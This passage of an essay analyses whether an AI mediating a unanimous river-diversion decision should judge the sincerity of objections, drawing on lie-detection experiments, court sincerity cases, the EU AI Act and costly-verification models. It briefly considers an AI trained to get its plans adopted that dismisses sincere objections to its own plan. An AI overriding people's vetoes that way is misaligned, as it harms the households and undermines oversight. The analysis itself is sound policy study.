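Some people will not object at all. Writing an objection takes time, may expose private matters and invites an accusation of lying. Suppose a household rates this burden at 10 and the benefit of a successful objection at 40. If it has a 74% chance of being believed, the expected benefit is about 30, so it objects. If the chance is 20%, the expected benefit is only 8, so it keeps quiet. Bertomeu and Cheynel likewise expect that senders who find communicating very burdensome would refuse to do it if they could.

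Under a unanimity rule, silence counts as agreement, so when people stop objecting, the AI loses information and gains permission to act. If families with graves on the riverbank stop objecting because nobody believes them, the AI may later conclude from the records that such families don't mind, which would give it even more reason to doubt the next family that objects.

Bluffers may be less easily discouraged than sincere objectors, particularly if they can hire someone to write for them. If 20 of 100 objections are insincere, and half the sincere objectors give up while no bluffer does, the insincere share rises from 20% to 33% (20 of the remaining 60). An AI that then became more suspicious would be reading the evidence correctly, but its own earlier suspicion would have produced much of that evidence.

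Discounting objections also changes what proposers do. The nine neighbours might offer the tenth household 5 instead of 27, knowing that the household would lose 20 and will refuse. If the AI wrongly dismisses the refusal, the neighbours save 22. If the AI accepts the refusal, they lose 7 from the delay and offer 27 a year later. The neighbours therefore gain on average from the low offer if the AI dismisses more than about 24% of sincere refusals, and a detector that is 74% accurate would dismiss 26%. Buyers in Winn and McCarter's land experiments offered too little even though nobody could dismiss a refusal as insincere. An AI that discounts objections should at least make an exception when the offer is below its own estimate of the household's loss.

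### What it takes to deter bluffing

The case for discounting as a policy is that people will stop using a tactic that fails. If modest households expect the AI to catch them, they will report a loss of 20, the AI will find more deals, and grave households will be easier to believe. In Sadakane and Tam's model, the listener pays for each check. Under the best arrangement, the information from the checks is worth only what they cost, so the whole net benefit comes from people who stay honest because the listener might check.

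Some experimental evidence supports deterrence. In *The lie deflator*, participants could cheat for money both before and after a mock polygraph test that gave them a random verdict. In one study, people cheated less after the test whichever verdict they received, while a control group showed no such reduction. Since the verdicts were random, the test deterred people without detecting anything. This is encouraging for a policy that relies on an imperfect detector, though taking a laboratory test once differs from dealing with an AI whose record people can study for years.

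Deterrence also depends on what happens to a household the AI catches. An honest modest household ends up 7 ahead, and a successful bluffer 69 ahead. The detection rate needed to make honesty pay is then:

| What a caught bluffer receives | Where that leaves it | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 27, the same as an honest household | 7 ahead | 100% |
| 20, enough to cover its loss | Even | 90% |
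| Nothing | 20 behind | 70% |

If the AI detects the bluff and pays the fair amount anyway, the household risks nothing by lying. Sadakane and Tam find the same problem with inspections that reveal the whole truth, because a liar who gets what an honest person would have got always has a reason to "try his luck". They therefore find that, at equal cost, a listener does better with a check that shows only whether a claim is false than with one that reveals the whole truth.

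Deterring bluffs by paying caught bluffers nothing conflicts with fairness. The penalty seems harsher than the lie deserves, and it is far harsher on sincere households that the detector flags by mistake. Even if deterrence works perfectly and nobody bluffs, a detector with 74% accuracy will flag 260 out of 1,000 sincere objections. To keep the threat credible, the AI has to divert those 260 rivers without paying anyone, although it knows that nobody is bluffing.

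On the earlier figures, a flag from this detector justifies overriding an objection only if at least 36% of objections are bluffs. If bluffing fell below that, an AI that goes by the evidence would stop acting on flags. Households could predict this, so bluffing would become safe again. Sadakane and Tam's listener is in a similar position, because checking claims is worthwhile only if some people still lie. Deterring nearly all bluffing would require a commitment to act on flags even when they are probably wrong, which the developers or the households would have to impose on the AI in advance.

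Whether such a commitment is desirable depends mostly on how often sincere households are falsely accused. If 26% were, the 260 mistaken diversions would cost the valleys 28,600. To make up for that, the policy would have to prevent 409 bluffs that would each have blocked a worthwhile diversion. With a detector that caught 70% of bluffs and falsely accused only 1% of sincere households, the cost would be 1,100, and preventing 16 bluffs would cover it. That policy could be defensible where the losses are only money and somebody compensates the ten households it wrongs. Tests of lie detection so far give no reason to think an AI could achieve those rates when judging how strongly people feel.

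Developers might believe an AI can withstand insincere objections when it can't. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews decision rules that machine learning systems learn from data. In one common method, a program searches for the lie that would benefit each participant most and trains the rule until those lies no longer help. If the search misses the best lies, the rule can look safe in training but fail against people who search harder. An AI tested against simulated bluffers would face the same risk from an association that had its own capable model and money to gain by bluffing.

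## Should humans, not the AI, judge sincerity?

An AI that dismisses the tenth household's objection is ruling on a challenge to its own plan. An old legal maxim holds that nobody should be a judge in their own cause, and courts apply it even when they don't suspect actual bias. In 1852 the British House of Lords set aside a ruling in favour of a canal company because Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor who made it, owned shares in the company. The judges accepted that the shares hadn't influenced him.

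The AI owns no shares in the river, but its developers may have trained it to get plans adopted, in which case dismissing objections would serve that goal. Even without that training, the same mistake can make it misjudge both the plan and the objection. If it overlooks something that the river gives the household, it will overrate the diversion and see no honest reason to refuse it. A bad plan therefore draws more sincere objections, and the AI that made it is more likely to misread them as insincere.

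This is an argument for separating the judge from the planner, and the judge could be a second AI from another developer. That would help less if both AIs had learned from similar data and had the same blind spots.

The case for a human judge needs other reasons. The household can question a human judge in person, and the valley's residents can remove a careless one. If the household appeals, another person can review the case afresh, while a second run of the same model will probably give the same answer. A judge who has lost a child may also understand at once why a family would refuse any sum for the riverbank, although few judges will share a very unusual attachment.

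Human judges have interests too. Each of the nine neighbours gains 10 if the river moves, and if a majority of them could declare the tenth household insincere, the unanimity rule would become majority rule. Strangers from another valley would have nothing to gain, but they would know little about the household. People can also misjudge honest people as dishonest because of their manner, as Lim and colleagues found with autistic adults. Human review would also be slow, since a panel that heard two objections a day would need about two working years to hear 1,000.

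### How courts test belief

American courts have long had to decide whether people sincerely hold beliefs that seem strange to others. *United States v. Ballard* (1944), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned the leaders of the "I Am" movement, who raised money by mail and claimed supernatural healing powers. The trial judge told the jury to ignore whether the claims were true and decide only whether the leaders honestly believed them, and the jury convicted them.

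The Supreme Court agreed that the First Amendment barred the jury from deciding whether the Ballards' beliefs were true. It sent their other objections back to a lower court, so it didn't settle whether the jury should have judged the Ballards' sincerity at all.

Two dissenting opinions in *United States v. Ballard*, as edited by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, disagree about that. Chief Justice Stone thought a state of mind is a fact, which people can misrepresent just as they can misrepresent their health. If a defendant claimed to have shaken hands with a saint in San Francisco, the government could prove he had never been there.

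Justice Jackson doubted that a jury could separate "what is believed from considerations as to what is believable". The best evidence that somebody lied about an experience is that it never happened, and the Court had just barred that evidence. He also expected that judges who didn't share a person's faith would fail to understand that person and almost certainly disbelieve them. But he would have allowed a prosecution for an ordinary false statement, such as telling donors their money would build a church and then spending it on oneself.

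Somebody can check the claim about the well in the valley, as with the handshake in San Francisco. Jackson's doubt applies to the family that believes the dead must lie undisturbed. A judge who finds that belief absurd will be quicker to think the family made it up, even if the judge tries to ask only whether the family believes it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Seeger* (1965) applied a similar distinction to men who refused military service on religious grounds. Draft boards couldn't reject a belief as false or incomprehensible, but they had to decide in every case whether the man "truly held" it. Seeger's conduct was good evidence of his sincerity. He had studied Quaker beliefs closely and gave his spare time to a Quaker service organisation.

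These cases also show that a human decision doesn't guarantee a proper appeal. Courts treated a local board's decision as final, even if it was wrong, as long as it had some basis in fact. In Jakobson's case, which the Court decided with Seeger's, an appeal board had rejected his claim without saying whether it thought him insincere or thought his belief merely a personal moral code. The court of appeals couldn't tell which, and ordered the charge against him dismissed.

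The boxer Muhammad Ali's appeal board gave no reasons either. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1971 because the board might have relied on grounds the government had since admitted were wrong. Anyone who judges the tenth household insincere, whether a person or an AI, should therefore have to record which statement they disbelieve and why.

### How hard should judges press?

Legal scholars disagree about how closely courts should examine sincerity. *Questioning Sincerity*, an article in the Stanford Law Review, argues that courts can expose false claims using objective evidence. Its example is a person who claims a religious objection to eating broccoli but knowingly eats it every week. A household that calls its riverbank sacred while selling gravel from it would raise the same suspicion. Such behavior is good evidence of insincerity, but not proof, because people sometimes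 break rules they sincerely believe in.

Chapman (2017) argues in *Adjudicating Religious Sincerity* that courts should use the ordinary rules of evidence to judge sincerity but should be forbidden to infer insincerity merely because a belief is implausible. He explains that other scholars have opposed any test of sincerity because it draws officials too deeply into religious questions. He later wrote for The Volokh Conspiracy that the Supreme Court had never directly decided whether courts may judge the sincerity of people who seek religious exemptions. He thinks they may, since an insincere claim is only a request to be excused from the law.

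Court practice seems to vary. *Religion as Disobedience* reviews nearly 350 federal appeals cases and concludes that sincerity is "in practice an empty requirement". But Mohammadi, who studied claims by Muslim prisoners, found lower courts using Islamic doctrine to dismiss such claims summarily, although higher courts insist on keeping sincerity apart from religious questions. The sincerity test can therefore still stop unpopular claimants who never reach an appeals court, even though almost everyone passes it there.

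### People with a lie detector

Letting people overrule an AI's judgments of sincerity may make those judgments less accurate. *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2021) examined 1,640 true and false answers about people's plans. A computer program classified 69% of them correctly. When human judges saw the program's verdict and could overrule it, accuracy fell to chance. When they could only adjust its score within limits, accuracy did not meaningfully change. Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest that people's habit of assuming honesty may explain the drop.

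*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) used statements closer to the valley's. People described operations, car accidents and missed deadlines, and some had reason to exaggerate, for example to get more money from an insurer. Each of 373 participants read ten statements with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had invented the AI and set its accuracy at either 89% or 54%.

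When the AI called a statement a lie, participants moved its rating an average of 19 points towards honesty on a 100-point scale, but when it called a statement true, they moved the rating only 5 points towards dishonesty. They changed its ratings most when it was most confident that a statement was a lie. Some of this is arithmetic, since anyone who ignored the AI and chose a rating near the middle would differ most from its extreme ratings.

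The loss of accuracy is harder to explain away. Given one true statement and one lie, the better AI would rate the true one as more honest about 90% of the time. Participants who saw its ratings would do so about 76% of the time. Those who saw the worse AI's ratings were not significantly more accurate than that AI. However, participants earned no money for accuracy and weren't told what would happen to a person they accused.

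von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, did attach money to the judgements. Their 2,040 participants each read one statement about somebody's weekend plans, knowing that half of all the statements were lies. A correct judgement earned a bonus of £0.50, and an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Some participants had no algorithm, some saw its prediction automatically, and others could ask for the prediction for £0.05.

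Without the algorithm, participants called 19% of statements lies. The figure rose to 30% when everyone saw the prediction, and to 58% among people who asked for it and received it. In another group, the researchers took requests but withheld the prediction. Those who had asked made accusations 28% of the time, against 21% for those who hadn't. That difference was not statistically significant, so the people who asked may not have been more suspicious by nature.

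It is possible to work out from these results how many of the accusations were fair:

| Who judged | Lies caught | Honest writers accused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| People who all saw its prediction | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| People who could choose to buy its prediction | 33% | 31% | 51% |
| The algorithm alone | 81% | 47% | 67% |

When everyone saw the prediction, people caught more than twice as many lies and wrongly accused hardly any more writers. When they could choose whether to see it, they caught slightly fewer lies and wrongly accused more writers. So an official who consults a detector only when she chooses to may be a worse judge than one who always sees its prediction.

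None of these arrangements would be accurate enough for the river case. If one objection in five is insincere, the AI can justify an override only if its test flags bluffers about 6.3 times as often as sincere households. The algorithm alone flagged liars only 1.7 times as often as honest writers. When everyone saw its prediction, people accused liars 1.5 times as often as honest writers.

Timing matters too. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, participants watched contestants on the British game show *Golden Balls*, where the prize averaged more than £13,000. Almost all the contestants promised to share it, but 46% then tried to take everything. An algorithm flagged contestants who seemed especially likely to keep or break their word, and three-quarters of the flags participants saw were right.

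Participants who saw the flags before the videos were 59.2% accurate across all the videos, compared with 54.4% for those who saw no flags. Those who saw the flags only after the videos were 55.4% accurate, which was not a significant improvement. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy point out that Kleinberg and Verschuere had shown people the program's verdict after the statement, which may be why the verdict helped so little.

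The valley must choose whether reviewers read the household's letter before or after they see the AI's opinion, and neither order makes human review an automatic safeguard. Reviewers who read the letter first will tend to keep their own view, even when the AI is right. If they see the AI's opinion first, they will use it more but be a less independent check on it.

These experiments tested quick judgements by strangers who couldn't ask questions. A panel that visited the riverbank, spoke to the family and had a week to decide might do much better. But reviewers with hundreds of objections to get through would work more like the participants in the experiments.

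### Weighing reasons instead of motives

Some groups avoid the question of motive. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, decides by "rough consensus" instead of voting. Pete Resnick describes this process in RFC 7282, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014). The chair of a group asks whether it has dealt properly with every objection, not how many people are on each side. The group may go ahead over an objection, but only after it has considered the problem raised and found a good reason to accept that problem.

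By this standard, a hundred people in favour and five against may not amount to consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody has answered. There may be consensus even when only five are in favour, if the hundred against them raise no unanswered objection. That could happen when a company recruits people to swell the opposition, and the chair can judge whether there is consensus without knowing who sent them.

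Resnick also rejects horse-trading, in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal and both proposals go ahead with their flaws intact. A modest household that claims its well will dry up would gain little under Resnick's approach. The group would check the well, and if it was safe, the objection would fail without anybody calling the family liars. If the well was at risk, the group would have to deal with that even if the household only wanted money.

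Rough consensus suits engineers because other people can examine a technical flaw. "We scattered our child's ashes there" is also a reason, but nobody can answer it with a better design, and somebody has to decide how much it counts. The family that gives its well as the reason, to avoid mentioning the ashes, would do badly, because the group would settle the question of the well and move on. Rough consensus also doesn't give anyone a veto. The chair decides when the group has answered an objection, subject to appeal. An AI acting as chair would therefore be judging its own plan again, though its reasons would be public and other people could test them.

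Governments in the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, tried something closer to a veto. In 1965 France began boycotting the Council, where the member governments made decisions, partly to resist a move from unanimity to majority voting. The boycott ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg compromise. The six governments agreed to try to find a solution that all could accept when a member's "very important interests" were at stake. France added that discussion must continue until everyone agreed. The other five didn't accept this, and the text recorded the disagreement.

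In practice, a government could declare that a vital interest was at stake and expect the others not to outvote it. No court or committee examined whether the claim was sincere, but a government that made it too often would annoy partners whose help it needed on other matters. Ten households that will go on sharing a valley might restrain one another in the same way, although a family about to move away has less to lose.

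The arrangement broke down in 1982, when Britain tried to block an increase in farm prices and was outvoted. Britain was using the farm prices to put pressure on the other members in a dispute over its contribution to the Community's budget. Several governments that supported the veto in principle held that it covered only vital interests affected by the proposal itself. In 1985, by contrast, West Germany successfully blocked a cut in grain prices, which directly affected its farmers.

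The governments that outvoted Britain only had to decide whether its objection concerned farm prices, not how much it cared about its budget contribution. The valley could use the same test if the tenth household blocked a decision about the river to get a road repaired. The test wouldn't catch a household that exaggerates how much the decision would harm it. The nine neighbours shouldn't apply the test themselves, because Britain's case shows how easily a majority can decide that a veto doesn't count.

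### Lie detectors in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) has no general ban on AI lie detectors, but it classes polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk when police use them, or when public authorities use them in migration, asylum and border control. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems have duties that include managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

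The Act has stricter rules on emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as their faces or voices. It forbids this at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it generally classes emotion recognition as high-risk, and whoever uses it must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

Under these definitions, the rules on emotion recognition would probably apply if the valley's AI judged the household's sincerity from a video call, but they wouldn't apply if it judged the same words in a letter, because ordinary text isn't biometric data. The AI might still count as high-risk if the procedure were a form of alternative dispute resolution, since the Act covers AI that helps to establish facts and apply the law in such procedures. But the Act doesn't specifically prohibit a private company's AI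 from reading a letter and deciding that its author is bluffing.

Under the Act, human overseers should also be able to disregard or reverse a high-risk system's output, and be aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much. The experiments suggest that overseers should know about the opposite mistake as well. Participants often rejected accurate accusations, and their freedom to overrule the system made the results worse.

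### Four ways to divide the work

The valley could let the AI decide, let it flag doubtful objections for people to decide, use it only to gather facts, or have nobody judge motive. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 objections are bluffs and that a detector correctly classifies 74% of the bluffs and 74% of the sincere objections. If the AI overrides every objection it flags, the valleys end up about 12,500 worse off than if no river had been moved.

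Suppose that human reviewers see each flag and respond as von Schenk and colleagues' participants did when everyone saw the prediction. They uphold 40% of the flags and also accuse 13% of the households that the detector cleared. If the reviewers may only lift flags, the loss falls to about 5,000. If they may also add flags, it rises to about 13,000, slightly more than if the AI decided alone. The participants believed that half the statements were lies, so reviewers who knew that bluffing was less common might accuse fewer households. Still, reviewers should be able to lift the AI's flags but not add their own.

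In this example, the reviewers reduce the harm by acting on fewer flags, not by choosing the right ones. With a much better detector, the same caution would lose much of the benefit. If the detector were 95% accurate on both kinds of objection, overriding everyone it flagged would gain the valleys about 8,900, but reviewers who upheld only 40% of its flags would reduce that to about 3,600. The real loss might be smaller, because Loconte and colleagues found that people follow a more accurate AI more closely. This potential loss is the best argument for letting the AI decide, but the argument depends on knowing that the detector is that good, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how accurately it judges the strength of people's feelings.

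An AI could gather facts without judging whether an objection is sincere. It could report that the well is safe, that the household once turned down 150 for the riverbank, and that the new channel would cross a grave. Reviewers would then have no AI verdict to influence them and could spend their time on questions that need human understanding. But the AI could still steer them by choosing which facts to include. If the file mentioned that the household dropped its objection to a road for 15 but left out the 150 it refused, the household would seem to be bluffing. The household should therefore see the file and be able to add to it, and the AI that designed the diversion shouldn't compile it.

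If nobody judged motives, no sincere household would lose its veto because of a false accusation. But the valleys would forgo up to 14,000 in the example, because all 200 bluffers could block worthwhile diversions or demand most of the gains.

| Arrangement | Effect compared with leaving every river alone | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides | Loses about 12,500 | It judges objections to its own plan |
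| AI flags, people may only lift flags | Loses about 5,000 | People follow or reject flags for the wrong reasons |
| AI gathers facts, people decide | Unknown | The choice of facts can steer the decision |
| Nobody judges motive | No change | Bluffers keep their vetoes |

With a detector this weak, the safest choice is for nobody to judge motive, especially where the veto protects someone's body, home or family graves. Where it protects only a share of a windfall, a wrong decision takes money from a household but nothing irreplaceable, so an outside panel working from an open file could reasonably test the household's claims. The AI might decide alone if the sums were small, every household had agreed to this in advance, and a person would hear any appeal. Without unanimous agreement, a household that never gave up its veto could lose it because the AI doubted its honesty.

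## Checking only the claims that decide the outcome

An AI could ignore people's motives and check only the facts they cite, such as whether a well would run dry. Checking takes time and money, so the AI would have to decide which claims to check and how much weight to give an unchecked objection. In *Costly verification in collective decisions*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2020) work out the best rule for a decision-maker choosing between a new policy and the status quo. Their model has no veto, but it is the closest formal match to an AI weighing objections it can investigate.

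### Plain votes and specific claims

Each person in the model has a "type", a number for how much the policy would add to or subtract from the total that the decision-maker wants to maximise. In the valley, nine households have a type of +10, and the tenth has a type of −20 or −200. People know only their own types. The AI wants to divert the river if the types add up to more than 0. It can't pay anybody, but it can check a household at a cost, and for now a check always reveals the true type. If the AI catches a household lying, it makes the decision that household doesn't want.

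Erlanson and Kleiner prove that the following rule does best on average, after subtracting the cost of the checks:

1. Everyone votes for or against the policy. A plain vote has a fixed weight.
2. Anyone may instead make a specific claim about how much is at stake for them. The claim counts for its stated size minus the cost of checking it.
3. The AI adds up both sides and provisionally picks the heavier one.
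4. It checks a claim on the winning side only if that claim was decisive, meaning that the other side would have won if the person had cast a plain vote.
5. If the claim is true, the decision stands. If it is false, the AI decides the other way.

Suppose a plain vote for the diversion has a weight of 10, a plain vote against it has a weight of 25, and a check costs 20. If nine households vote for the diversion and the tenth casts a plain vote against it, the AI goes ahead, because 90 is more than 25. If the tenth household instead claims a loss of 200, its objection counts for 180 after subtracting the cost of a check. That is enough to outweigh its neighbours' votes, so the AI checks the claim. It leaves the river where it is if the loss turns out to be grave, and goes ahead with the diversion if the loss is modest.

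When a household claims a loss of 100, the AI counts it as only 80 and so diverts the river without checking the claim. A check would cost 20, which is more than it could save the valley. Even if the household is honest, its loss exceeds its neighbours' gain by only 10.

The rule also spares most people an investigation. Erlanson and Kleiner assume that being checked doesn't burden a person, but a family may hate having a stranger go through its papers, which is another reason not to check claims that can't change the result.

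They suggest that the European Commission could use the same approach when it reviews large mergers. The Commission studies internal documents, sends out questionnaires and visits sites to test claims about how much more efficient a merger would make the companies. Under their rule, the Commission would first work out which claims could change its decision, and it might assume a standard gain for companies that offered no proof.

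### Why exaggeration doesn't help

A household that would lose 20 from the diversion never gains by exaggerating. If enough other households object, its plain vote is enough to keep the river in place. If its plain vote isn't enough, it can stop the diversion only with a larger claim, but that claim would be decisive, so the AI would check it, find the lie and divert the river anyway. This is true whatever the other households stand to gain or lose, so the household doesn't need to guess those amounts.

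The penalty is also mild. When the AI catches a decisive lie, it makes the decision it would have made if the household had been honest. That is enough to keep people honest because the check never fails.

The argument holds only if the other households are honest. Suppose two households would each lose 20 and the other eight would each gain 10. With plain votes, the objectors have 50 against 80, and the river moves. If both objectors claim 200, they have 360. If either cast a plain vote instead, they would still have 205, so neither claim is decisive. The AI therefore checks neither, and both bluffs succeed. Erlanson and Kleiner's working paper shows this problem with two people who exaggerate their support for a policy, and the arithmetic is the same for objectors. An AI could also check claims that are decisive together, but it would have to carry out more checks.

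The AI must also keep checking even if it never catches anyone, because bluffing would become safe again if it stopped. Erlanson and Kleiner therefore assume that the decision-maker can commit in advance to checking.

Honesty is more fragile when the AI can make only a fixed number of checks. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, consider an official who can check fewer applications than she has work permits to give out. The best rule gives some permits to the strongest applicants and usually leaves others for a lottery, so that weaker applicants have something to lose by lying. But a weak applicant who knew that many strong ones had applied would expect no permits to be left for the lottery, and would do better to lie. Strangers applying for permits rarely know this much about one another, though neighbours in a valley might.

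### Why plain votes all weigh the same

A fixed weight seems crude because it counts a household that would lose 5 as much as one that would lose 30, but it is meant to reduce the number of checks.

The people most tempted to lie are those who least often get their way by being honest. Suppose that, across many plans, an honest mild objector gets their way 30% of the time, while someone who claims a grave loss gets theirs 80% of the time. To remove the temptation, the AI has to check the grave claim, and be ready to reject it, in at least 50% of cases, which is the difference between the two rates. If it raises the mild objector's chance to 40%, it needs to check the grave claim in only 40% of cases. Giving the mildest objectors more weight makes a few decisions worse, but it lets the AI check everyone who makes a larger claim less often.

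For decisions that involve only two people, Erlanson and Kleiner give a formula for the fixed weight. On average, objections should weigh as much as objectors would really lose. Suppose 80% of objectors would lose 20 and the rest would lose 200, an average of 56. If a check costs 20, a claim of 200 weighs 180, and a plain vote must weigh 25:

0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 180 = 56

If a check costs 40, the claim gets a weight of 160 and the plain vote a weight of 30. So when claims are expensive to check, the AI should rely on them less and give plain votes more weight. With ten households the calculation is harder, and 25 is only a rough guide.

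### When a check can miss a lie

Erlanson and Kleiner also study checks that expose a lie only with probability *p* and otherwise seem to confirm it. The chance that a check misses a lie limits how much any objection can count.

A household with a small loss can always say what a household with a grave loss would say. Even if the AI checks every such claim, the lie survives with probability 1 − *p*. The household will stay honest only if honesty works at least as well:

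weakest objector's chance of blocking ≥ (1 − *p*) × strongest objector's chance of blocking

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives the limit:

strongest objector's chance of blocking ≤ weakest objector's chance of blocking / (1 − *p*)

The percentages here are averages across all the situations the other households might be in. Suppose the weakest objector blocks 30% of plans and a check catches half of all lies. If the AI let people with grave losses block 80% of plans, the weakest objector could block 40% by claiming a grave loss, and so would gain by lying. If the AI let them block 60%, the same lie would block 30%, no more than honesty would. The limit is therefore 60%, even for a household telling the truth about a terrible loss.

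| Chance that a check exposes a lie | Limit for the strongest objector if the weakest blocks 30% of plans | Limit if the weakest blocks 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% |
| 25% | 40% | 13% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 70% | 100% | 33% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% |

An AI that is poor at detecting lies must therefore limit how much weight it gives an intense objection, even a sincere one. If it can't detect any lies about grief, it can give a heartbroken family no more influence than the mildest objector. A rule that tolerates some lying wouldn't help, because mild objectors could still copy intense ones.

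The AI can raise the limit by letting weak objections succeed more often, but then it also blocks more plans that are worthwhile. If its checks catch half of all lies, people facing grave losses can be sure of blocking a plan only if the mildest objectors block half of all plans.

An AI can also improve its checks. Erlanson and Kleiner assume that checking the same person twice reveals nothing new. But if a second, independent check also caught half of all lies, the two together would catch 75%, and the limit in the 30% example would disappear.

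The limit often has no effect. If supporters and objectors are equally numerous and feel equally strongly on average, even a plain vote succeeds at least half the time, and catching more than half of all lies is enough. The limit matters most when a few objectors face many supporters, as the tenth household does.

When checks are unreliable, the AI also has to subtract the cost of a check divided by *p*, the probability that the check works. If a check costs 20 and works half the time, the AI subtracts 40 from a claim, and the tenth household needs a loss of more than 130 to outweigh its neighbours.

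Checking only decisive claims also stops working, because a liar would then risk nothing. If the AI caught the lie, the household would get the same decision as if it had been honest, and if the AI missed it, the household would get its way. The AI must therefore sometimes check claims that weren't decisive, and decide against the liar in those cases too. Suppose three households object to diverting a river, and any two objections would have been enough to stop it. If the AI catches one household exaggerating and diverts the river as a penalty, the two honest households suffer as well.

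In the model this never happens, because nobody lies. But Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) point out in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* that real people may misreport even when honesty is best for them, because they make mistakes or don't see why it is best.

### Checks that accuse honest people

In Erlanson and Kleiner's model, a failed check misses a lie but never makes an honest person look like a liar. A real check could make an honest person look like a liar, for example if a survey wrongly found that a well was safe or a doctor overlooked an illness.

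Meir and colleagues study students who report their own scores on a home exam. The school can call some of them in for a supervised retest. If a retest measures ability perfectly, the best rule is to give everyone a minimum grade without a check and retest students more often the higher the score they report. If the minimum is 50 and liars get 0, the school would retest 37.5% of students who reported 80 and half of those who reported 100. A weak student who falsely reported 80 would get 50 on average, the same grade she could get without lying. But if an honest student can have a bad day, she may score lower on the retest than she reported and be penalized as a liar.

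More checking isn't always better when checks can wrongly flag honest people. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models an institution, such as a lender, that scores applicants and can check what they submit. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, faking the paperwork costs 0.2, and getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than getting the loan. A 40% chance of detection is then enough to deter faking. If the lender wrongly flags honest applicants a quarter as often as it catches fakers, it flags 10% of honest applicants at that level. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would deter no one else and double that share to 20%.

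The lender could instead make the penalty harsher and check less. Potential fakers respond only to the chance of getting caught multiplied by what they would lose, so doubling the loss and halving the chance deters them just as well. The lender then flags half as many honest applicants but harms each of them more. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the harm rises faster than the penalty, so the total harm grows. A lender that doesn't bear this harm prefers rarer checks and harsher penalties than a planner who cares about everyone would. An AI whose developers measured only how many worthwhile plans went ahead would have the lender's incentive.

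### Grief and vetoes

Erlanson and Kleiner designed their rule for information based on "hard facts". The family that scattered a child's ashes on the riverbank can't prove that its loss amounts to 200. If the AI counts only what it can check, the family has only a plain vote, and the diversion goes ahead by 90 to 25. A farmer who would lose 200 in crops could show his accounts and stop the diversion. The rule therefore favours losses that leave records over equally large losses that don't.

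The rule also replaces the veto with a weighted vote. When the diversion needs unanimous consent, any household can stop it without exaggerating. A household with a modest objection exaggerates in the hope that its neighbours will pay it to agree, and the model excludes such payments. An AI that adopted the whole rule would weaken every household's veto without addressing the main reason for bluffing.

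Under a unanimity rule, an AI can still ask first what depends on a claim. If the family says no and wants nothing in return, the size of its loss doesn't change the outcome, so the AI should leave the river alone without investigating. If a household wants compensation for a dry well, the condition of the well affects what its neighbours should offer, so the AI can check the well and tell them what it finds. The household may still refuse the offer.

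### Checking a claim without judging a motive

The AI can test a household's well without asking why the household mentioned it, just as internet engineers using rough consensus can assess an objection without asking why someone raised it. If the AI judged motives instead, it could dismiss a greedy household whose well is failing and believe an honest one that wrongly thinks its well is unsafe.

The US Social Security Administration (2016) made a similar distinction in a ruling on disability claims. It dropped the word "credibility" from its policy on assessing symptoms, and explained that the assessment "is not an examination of an individual's character". According to the Social Security Administration (2017), officials use medical and other evidence to judge how intense and persistent the symptoms are. Nobody can observe another person's pain directly, but medical records and the person's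 ability to work can provide evidence of it.

An AI may be suspicious before it checks anything, for example because a letter sounds rehearsed. *Costless Information and Costly Verification* (Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2023) shows how a decision-maker can best use a private hint about whether a person's claim is true. If the hint is favourable enough, the decision-maker grants the request without a check. Otherwise the decision-maker refuses it, unless the person appeals, and every appeal leads to a check. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle compare this to a court that drops a weak case early and otherwise lets the defendant demand a trial. In the valley, a household whose letter seemed suspicious might have to ask for a survey of its well, but the survey would settle the matter.

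They also find that the decision-maker usually gains nothing by keeping the hint secret, so the AI could tell the household what it suspects and why. Secrecy can help in one case, when the hint that supports a person's claim also makes it less worthwhile to give them what they want. But their rule relies on perfect checks, and an appeal does little for a family whose loss nobody can verify.

Claims about health, income and access are the best candidates for checking, though a check rarely covers the whole loss:

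| Objection | What the AI could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "The dust would make my asthma worse" | The diagnosis, past treatment and expected dust levels | How much the person would suffer |
| "We would lose a third of our income" | Tax returns, sales records and how much water the crops need | What losing the farm would mean to the family |
| "I couldn't get to the clinic" | The new route, its slopes and how long the journey takes | How far the person could cope with a longer journey |
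| "We couldn't bear to lose this place" | How long the family has used the riverbank, and what happened there | Almost all of the loss |

If a check shows that a claim is false, the AI should remove only the weight that depended on that claim. The household's plain objection would still count. A false reason can hide a real loss, so the AI should ask whether the household has another reason before treating the matter as settled.

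## Payments that make exaggeration unprofitable

A family can't prove how much it would grieve for a riverbank, but the AI could charge it for making a claim large enough to block the river's diversion. If the charge were more than a family would pay to avoid a modest loss but less than it would pay to avoid a grave one, only families facing a grave loss would want to pay, and nobody would have to judge their sincerity.

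### The Clarke tax

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), economists before 1970 generally thought that people would never reveal what a shared project was worth to them. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves then found payments that make honesty each person's best choice, whatever anyone else says. Under the Clarke tax, anyone whose report changes the decision pays what the change costs everyone else.

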